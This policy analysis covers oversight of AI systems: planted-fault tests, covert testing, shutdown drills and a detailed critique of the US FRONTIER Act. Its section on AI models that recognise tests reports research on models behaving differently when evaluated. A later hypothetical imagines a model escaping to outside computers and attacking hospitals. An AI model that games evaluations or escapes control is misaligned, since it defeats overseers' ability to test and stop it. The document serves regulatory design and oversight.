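| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Under the illustrative benefits clause, officers "must catch at least 90% of the planted errors". A team that catches 27 out of 30 passes, but a team that catches only 76% of errors on average would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The clause should instead require the agency to show, with 95% confidence, that its officers catch at least 90% of errors.

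Good teams also often fail a short test. Officers who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the examiner plants 200 errors and allows 12 misses, the same officers pass about 80% of the time, while a team that catches 90% passes only about 3% of the time. Over six months, 200 errors is about eight a week. An agency that is confident in its staff should prefer the longer test.

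These figures hold only if the faults are independent and represent the errors that really occur, and if the reviewers don't know which cases are tests. If all 29 faults are copies of one error, a team that knows that error will catch every copy, and the examiner learns about as much as from a single fault. If all 29 are easy, catching them doesn't show that the team would catch hard ones. Even when these conditions are met, the result applies only to the team as a whole. If ten reviewers share 29 faults, each sees about three, which is far too few to judge anyone individually.

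### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports, and undercover testers regularly try to get forbidden items past it. In one series, screeners reportedly failed 67 of 70 tests (The Washington Times, 2015). Seventy tests are enough to show that performance was this poor. If the tests were typical and independent, the screeners' true detection rate is very unlikely to have been above 11%.

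The detailed results are classified, but Roth (2015), in *TSA*, outlined them for Congress as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA. His auditors, who had no special knowledge or training, tested eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results. Equipment, procedures and people all failed. A checklist of equipment and staff would have missed these failures, because a checkpoint works only if all three work together.

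The Washington Times reported that the June disclosure led to the removal of the TSA's acting head. Roth reported that within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results, the department's secretary had ordered a plan to correct the problems. The TSA redesigned its own covert tests in 2016, and GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that the TSA had revised screeners' training to address risks the tests had exposed.

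It is much less clear that screening improved. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) told the Senate that the inspector general's office had already run eight covert audits of screening since 2004. One in 2014 found checked-baggage screening no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment. In 2019 the same office reported persistent and troubling problems (DHS OIG, 2019).

One reason was that nobody had to fix what the tests found. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a process that the TSA created in 2015 to deal with weaknesses across the agency. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses that the agency's testers had submitted. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO reported that, after the audit, the department added time frames for steps such as naming the person in charge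 of a repair. A statute that requires tests should set such deadlines from the start. PolicyRisk's *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019* (2019) summarises a 2019 bill in Congress that paired at least three covert testing projects a year with a system for correcting the weaknesses they revealed.

GAO also found that some of the tests were not really covert. TSA staff at each airport and testers from headquarters ran the same scenarios, and GAO compared their results from about 15,600 tests. At passenger checkpoints, local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates than headquarters testers did. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always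 used the same bag.

Another TSA office protected its tests better. It told the airport's security chief just before testing, tested several checkpoints at once and left before word could spread. It chose airports at random and decided before testing which results it would exclude, so that nobody could later discard an embarrassing one. An AI regulator can use all of these methods, and should not let the organisation being tested run the tests alone.

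### Timed shutdown drills

Even overseers who catch every fault must be able to stop the system in time. The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, would fine companies up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. But it would not require them to rehearse or time a shutdown, so a company might discover during its first emergency that the switch does not work.

Before a larger airliner can carry passengers, aviation rules require its maker to show that a full load of people can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, with half the exits blocked. A regulator could run a similar drill on an AI system, without warning and limited to one region or one group of users. The regulator would time the drill from the moment it plants the trigger until logs show that no copy of the system covered by the drill is still acting. It would then check that the fallback worked and that the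 company could restart the system safely.

The drill should time each stage separately. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the company's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. Nearly 90% of the delay came during that last stage, so a drill that tested only the alarm would have missed the main problem.

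Some drills should also produce far more flags than staff can normally review. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues accept, but only a drill can show how much faster.

Companies will object that drills interrupt a service people depend on. Starting with a small group of users at a quiet hour reduces the disruption, but later drills have to include busy periods, as well as nights, when the engineer needed may be asleep. If a company cannot safely stop its system for ten minutes in one region, the regulator should know that before an emergency.

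### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A test can also fail because the product behaves differently during testing. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. Regulators ran those tests in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The software recognized a test from signs such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When it detected a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

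Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment inside the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

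Such software, called a defeat device, was already illegal in the United States and Europe, but the ban had achieved little because the official test could not detect violations. Within days of announcing the violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, but declined to say what they would be. The EU, which had been developing road tests since before the scandal, began requiring them for new models in September 2017. As a concession to manufacturers, it at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later lowered that allowance.

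An AI law can likewise forbid developers from building or training a system to behave better in tests than in use. It also needs an equivalent of the road test, in which the regulator compares test results with records of what the system did for real customers.

### AI models that recognise tests

AI models can behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, even if no engineer intended it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Pistillo and colleagues, citing 2026 reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, write that models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response. They add that standard tests recently failed to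 distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic had trained to misbehave.

A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well in use, but a good test result is not enough to establish that it will. A regulator can ask developers to report how often a model shows signs of recognising a test, and whether its behaviour changes when it does. A statute should also not exempt models that pass a test before release from monitoring in use, which is the best available check on that test.

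The problem also affects planted-fault tests when one AI model monitors another. Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests plausibly overstate detection, because human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A regulator should therefore treat a measured detection rate as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

### When a measure becomes a target

People also adapt to measures that affect their pay or reputation. In the early 2000s the British government required English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The figures improved more than the service to patients. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable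 once people use it as a target.

Overseers could meet a target for catching planted faults by rejecting every doubtful case. They would catch nearly all the errors but wrongly refuse many people. The remedy is to pair each measure with another that gets worse when someone games the first.

| Measure | How to game it | What to measure alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | Reject anything doubtful | Correct cases wrongly rejected |
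| Time to respond to an alarm | Open the alarm quickly and do nothing | Time until the harmful activity stops, taken from system logs |
| Shutdown time | Rehearse when the best engineers are on duty | Results of unannounced drills at night |
| Errors found in use | Look for fewer | An outsider's random sample, and successful appeals |

A real improvement on one measure can give a false impression of how well oversight works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface that showed people checking an AI agent's work what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The interface would have counted as a success under a law that rewarded speed alone.

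Secrecy helps if it is limited to the faults themselves, which the regulator should also replace often. It should publish its method, the number of faults and the results. The TSA's detection rates are classified because terrorists could exploit them, but a benefits agency's detection rate is of no use to an attacker, and the people the agency sends debt notices to have good reason to want it published.

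Tests with planted faults also measure only whether reviewers catch errors that somebody thought of. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which requires data on outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes one way for AI companies to collect such data. For a random sample of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI assisted the review, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If serious defects keep turning up months after reviewers approved the work, the review is failing, even if reviewers catch the planted faults.

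Outcome data can also mislead, because reported defects rise when people look harder. If reported defects double while people still catch the same share of planted faults, the system probably got worse.

### Review and expiry clauses

A legislature that passes an oversight law today is partly guessing at what will work. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a set date, and an expiry clause ends all or part of the law unless the legislature renews it. Both depend on evidence collected early, because nobody can reconstruct it years later. If 4% of an agency's debts are wrong in 2031, evaluators can tell little about whether the law helped unless someone measured the error rate before it took effect.

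| What a later legislature will ask | What to record, and from when |
|---|---|
| Did harmful errors fall? | The error rate in a random sample, starting at least six months before the duties apply |
| Do overseers catch errors? | Every planted-fault result, with the number of faults, misses and wrong rejections |
| Can they stop the system in time? | The time each stage of each drill took |
| What did the law cost? | Staff hours, delays for the public, and products that firms withdrew |
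| What did the law miss? | A list of exempt systems, and incidents involving them |

Even good records may not show what the law achieved, because the software will also have changed. If the duties apply first to a randomly chosen half of hospitals and to the rest a year later, the regulator can compare the two groups, much as the researchers in Gujarat compared plants under different audit rules. The delay leaves some patients without the protection, so it makes most sense where the regulator could not inspect every hospital at once anyway.

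Someone other than the body under review should collect or check the evidence. In 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators new surveillance powers, some of which were set to expire at the end of 2005. When Congress renewed most of these in 2006, it also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of letters that demand private records without a judge's approval. The audit, published in 2007, found serious misuse and showed that the FBI had understated to Congress how many requests it made. Congress had returned to the subject because of the expiry date, but the FBI's own reports would not have revealed the problem.

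An expiry clause can end a useful law if a divided legislature fails to renew it, and companies that dislike the law need only block a vote. For a basic duty such as monitoring, a fixed review date and a requirement that the government respond to the review are therefore better than an expiry clause. Expiry clauses suit emergency powers, which governments tend to keep, and exemptions, which companies tend to keep. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a new emergency power but has no expiry clause.

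A legislature can also make the safeguards permanent but let the permission to use a system expire. For example, a benefits agency's authority to raise debts with software could end after four years unless parliament votes to extend it. The agency would then need to give parliament convincing evidence that its officers catch wrong debts, and could no longer keep using the software by delaying.

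## The FRONTIER Act examined clause by clause

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines a published safety plan, audits, licensed outside verifiers, deadlines for reporting incidents and a power to stop a model. It is a good bill for trying out the eight decisions because it includes so many of the usual oversight measures.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17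 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled. The bill lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, so there is still time to fix the wording.

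The table sorts the provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by the eight decisions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be the regulator and would license private "independent verification organizations" ("verifiers" here). A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

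| Decision | Specified | Delegated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | The Under Secretary, verifiers and, in emergencies, the Secretary of Commerce | Who qualifies as a verifier | A named person inside the company with power to stop a model |
| What they oversee | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including internal use | Raising that threshold | Capable models below it |
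| What information they receive | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of internal risks; verifiers' access to records, staff and systems | Further contents of incident reports | Protection for employees who report dangers |
| What triggers action | A "critical safety incident"; an imminent catastrophic risk | Minimum standards for the company's own risk thresholds | A trigger that someone can measure |
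| What they may do | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | When corrections become compulsory | Orders for dangers short of catastrophe |
| How fast | 72 hours to report an incident; 72 hours for a verifier to refer an imminent danger | Time to comply with an emergency order | A deadline for officials to read a report or decide on a referral |
| How they prove the ability | Yearly audit; verifier's report at least every six months | Verifiers' test methods | Planted-fault tests and shutdown drills |
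| What follows if it is missing | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation | Details of when a verifier loses its licence | A rule that the model stops until someone fixes the fault |

### Which companies and models it covers

The bill has three tiers, and each inherits the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
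| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration; quarterly risk summaries |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

The office of Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, emphasises that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. This spares small firms the cost of audits. But a developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so King's objection about the rich research company with no revenue applies to both the middle and top tiers.

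The safety framework and the emergency power apply to each frontier model separately and do not cover a frontier developer's other models. The Secretary could not use this bill to suspend a model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, however dangerous it proved. Kaplan reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than that.

The clause on updating thresholds contradicts itself. It requires the Under Secretary to set them at the level that captures the developers who pose catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the clause permits only increases. Replacing "increase" with "change" would fix this. The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but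 a committee shouldn't leave the definition of who is covered to a court.

The bill arguably takes too narrow a view of harm. It would not cover Robodebt, biased hiring software or a bleed detector that misses one patient in each of 200 hospitals, because none of these is a single catastrophic incident of the listed kinds. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A good defence of the narrow scope is that a new regulator with few experts should start with the worst dangers, but this defence depends on other laws covering the rest.

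### The framework, the audit and the verifier

Each year an outside auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only very large developers must also hire a verifier to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. A company in the middle tier could therefore pass every audit with a weak framework, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are strict.

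The provisions on verifiers are among the best in the bill. Verifiers can see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use, and they must disclose any limits on their access. They send each report to the regulator and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to suppress an unfavorable one. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the result within 30 days of the original report.

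This procedure does not expressly require the company to make the corrections. The company could meet the deadline by replying that it intends to do nothing. The bill refers in passing to "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether those rules would bind developers or only verifiers.

The registration clause is much firmer. No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model without filing a form that gives its address, owners and contact details. A company could therefore be stopped for an out-of-date form but not for a damning report from its verifier. Adding one sentence would fix this: "A developer may not release a model, or use it internally, after a verifier has found its safeguards inadequate, until the verifier confirms the repair or the Under Secretary overrules the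 finding."

The developer also chooses its verifier, and the bill provides no other source of payment. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on the factories' owners routinely reported false readings. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the Under Secretary to find a verifier independent of the AI industry before licensing it. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the bill also makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few small organisations could take the risk of checking a frontier model without some such protection, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only thing keeping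 verifiers honest.

GAO would report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they remain independent. This would give Congress early warning of capture, but GAO can only recommend changes. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal was stricter. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Congress could adopt that idea by having the Under Secretary assign the verifier and collect the fee.

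The verifiers would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers then have another year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one gets its licence. Even if the first licence came on the day the rules appeared, these developers could wait about 18 months before hiring anyone, and the first report could take another six months. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so an unwilling Under Secretary could postpone the scheme indefinitely.

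A smaller defect is that two clauses conflict on the yearly audit. One has the company send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while the other requires an unredacted copy of anything the company redacts before publication. A company that wanted to hide audit findings from the Under Secretary would rely on the first clause.

### Can a verifier apply the standard?

Verifiers have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

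Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits in a year, and a verifier estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second verifier looks at the same evidence and estimates 10%, which raises the expected loss to $100 billion, so the model fails. Neither verifier can show that the other is wrong, because there is no record of such disasters from which to calculate a rate.

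The result also depends on what the verifier compares the model with. If the developer's previous model already provides $45 billion of those benefits at negligible risk, the new model adds only $5 billion and fails even on the first verifier's estimate. The definition doesn't specify whether to count all the benefits or only the additional ones.

Even with perfect estimates, the standard would permit too much risk. The more valuable a model is, the more danger its developer may impose on everyone else. Benefits of $50 billion would justify almost a 5% yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, and the people who suffer it might not be the ones who benefited. The standard also doesn't require cheap precautions. A $10 million safeguard that halved the 1% risk would save an expected $5 billion, but the developer could leave it out because the model already passes.

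Supporters of a flexible standard can point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks and doesn't need a separate statute for every disease. But its reviewers have trials that count recoveries and side effects in real patients. Supporters can also argue, correctly, that Congress would do worse if it wrote today's safety tests into law. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common method. If the Under Secretary doesn't require one, each verifier will use the benchmarks and methods in its own licence application, and developers can choose the verifier whose methods are most convenient.

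Congress can't expect two honest verifiers to apply the standard as drafted in the same way. It could keep the standard as a statement of purpose and give verifiers narrower questions to answer, such as whether the model exceeds a published limit on a dangerous capability, what share of planted misuse the safeguards catch, and whether there is a further safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it would remove. British workplace safety law has used a test like the last one for decades. It requires employers to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

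### An escaped model, hour by hour

Suppose a very large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model when the model escapes onto computers outside the company. Suppose also that everyone obeys the bill but takes all the time it allows.

| Hour | What happens | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model copies itself to rented computers, and the company's monitor raises an alarm | No deadline for reading the alarm |
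| 2 | An engineer confirms the escape | The company must report to the Under Secretary by hour 74 |
| 8 | The engineer sees the copies disabling hospital computers in several cities | The company must tell a law enforcement agency by hour 32 |
| 30 | The verifier hears about the attack on the news and asks for the logs | The company must provide them promptly, but had no duty to call the verifier |
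| 48 | The verifier concludes that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by hour 120 |
| 74 | The company's report arrives | The Under Secretary must review it, with no deadline |
| 120 | The verifier's referral arrives | The Secretary may act at once, or not at all |

Only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, and the verifier's referral might not reach the Secretary until five days after the escape. The company could prevent this delay by telephoning at hour 2, and the Secretary could serve an order that afternoon without waiting for a technical assessment. But a legislator has to consider what happens when people are slow, frightened or badly advised. The 72 hours start only when the company "learns facts" that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred. If the alarm went unread for two days, the company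 could argue that the deadline had moved to hour 120.

A better clause would require the company to make a brief call to both the Secretary and the Under Secretary within four hours after the alarm, and to tell its verifier at the same time.

The bill improves on California's SB 53 in one respect, by treating any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. But it doesn't define "loss of control", and companies will disagree about whether a brief escape from a test environment counts. Kelley reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models. A definition of "loss of control" would be a useful part of that language.

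The emergency power itself has a more serious gap. An order suspends or restricts a developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it wouldn't bind a cloud company that has unwittingly rented computers to the escaped model. The order would stop the developer from running the model, but the copies attacking the hospitals might continue until another authority intervened. Congress could let the Secretary order any company that hosts an escaped copy to disconnect it. Unlike the separate AI Kill Switch Act, the bill also doesn't require the developer to have a working means of shutdown.

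### Forty-five days without a judge

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too immediate to wait. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding.

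The orders the Act allows are a large improvement on the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Each must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. Congress receives a copy within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The Secretary can also restrict a single use or group of users and leave the rest of the service running.

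Those who think the stop power is too strong have a good argument about the limits on court review. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must produce adequate evidence, but also picks the hearing officer and makes the decision. Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims. If a company requests a hearing on day 10, it might lose on day 40, and the order might then lapse on day 45 without any court ruling on whether the Secretary had enough evidence. A government with a grudge against a company could keep its best model off the market for six weeks this way, though it could not repeat the order on the same facts.

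Others will think the power is too weak, since the Secretary can use it only when a catastrophe is imminent. The Secretary can't use it if a model is about to help criminals steal $900 million without injuring anyone. The Secretary also doesn't have to act when a verifier finds danger.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have asked a court to set aside an order issued on that ground. But the government might have replied that it was concerned about a lesser threat to national security, and used export law again.

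Both groups of critics could accept a compromise in which the Secretary keeps the power to act immediately, gains milder powers for lesser dangers, and must defend any order before a judge within 14 days. The bill already assigns challenges to final orders to a single federal court in Washington and requires the court to expedite them. A small amendment would let that court hear challenges to provisional orders as well.

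### Fines and money

The ordinary maximum fine is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. This is about five hours of revenue for a developer that has just entered the top tier, with $5 billion of revenue over three years, and about 40 minutes of revenue for OpenAI, based on its reported 2025 revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed in June that penalties should depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would deter large and small companies more evenly. Defying an emergency order carries heavier penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

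A drafting slip weakens the ordinary fines. The list of offences under the verification section omits the clause that requires developers to keep the records behind each assessment, so a developer would not face the daily fine for destroying those records. The list does include the preceding clause, even though that clause is about state attorneys general and places no duty on developers.

The Under Secretary's office has to judge whether a verifier's methods are sound and whether a developer's objections are honest, but the bill provides no money to hire experts. Registration fees may cover only the cost of the register, and the bill contains no appropriation or special pay scale. Extending the fee to cover the whole cost of supervision, as nuclear operators' fees do, would solve most of the funding problem. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no power to enter a developer's premises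 and no fixed term, and the Under Secretary answers to a Secretary whose department also promotes American exports.

### Other proposals

Anthropic and its chief executive have put forward three sets of ideas in six months. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June framework, proposed regular risk reports and independent evaluators, neither of which California or New York requires. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for legislation.

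| Measure | Outside check | Emergency stop | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Secretary acts first; court review only of final orders | Overrides them on three subjects |
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluator, with a system of rating and assignment | Government may block risky models | Overrides them only if federal law is at least as strict |
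| Anthropic's circulated bill | Evaluators need no licence | Government must first prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording |
| Amodei's November principles | Outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies | Government may block risky training | Not among the five principles |
| California's SB 53 | None compulsory | None | Would largely give way to the FRONTIER Act |
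| New York's RAISE Act | None compulsory | None | Would largely give way to the FRONTIER Act |

Amodei's principles include a limit on how fast AI systems may help build their successors, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Without such a pause, a developer could train and use several new models between a verifier's six-monthly reports. The bill reduces that danger by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the verifier has to notice the change first.

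*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The worry is that a leading company will write rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act's tiers largely address this, because the most expensive duties fall only on companies with billions in revenue. They don't address the other worry about capture, which is that the largest companies will come to control the verifiers they hire.

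### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws on fraud or discrimination. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute they have in mind. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill by the time the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with the sponsors' June draft.

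That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers three defined subjects but has no end date. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it "the best proposal (so far)" in an analysis quoted in the *ICYMI* release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

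The best argument for a single national rule is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies and export powers to deal with one. A single rule also avoids duplication. A developer that loses control of a model should not have to work out during the emergency which incidents it must report to California within 15 days and which to New York within 72 hours.

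But the bill preempts more state law than it replaces. Its federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, while it bars states from imposing duties on any company that builds an AI model. This would block the easiest way to correct the federal threshold once more efficient training makes it outdated. If California responded by lowering its own threshold to 10²⁵, the new rule would be void, and no federal rule would take its place.

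The timing has the same defect, because the ban has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce developers' existing duties.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the ban covers California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations and that the ban affects only later laws, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Although the clause is meant to provide certainty, developers and states would probably spend a year or more in court resolving the question.

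Whistleblower protection for employees could vary by state. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the June text, had a section prohibiting retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but the July bill has none. California's protection for safety staff would probably survive because it falls outside the three subjects, but it would not help an engineer in a state without such a law. Restoring the June section would protect engineers in those states too.

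Congress should override state law only where federal law is at least as strict, a principle from Anthropic's June framework. A committee could write it into the bill as follows: "A state may not enforce a duty against a developer while an equivalent or stricter federal duty applies to that developer and that model. This section expires after four years." California could then keep enforcing SB 53 until the federal duties began, and could regulate efficient models that the federal threshold misses. A developer that wanted relief from state rules would also have a reason to press the Under Secretary to license the first verifier.
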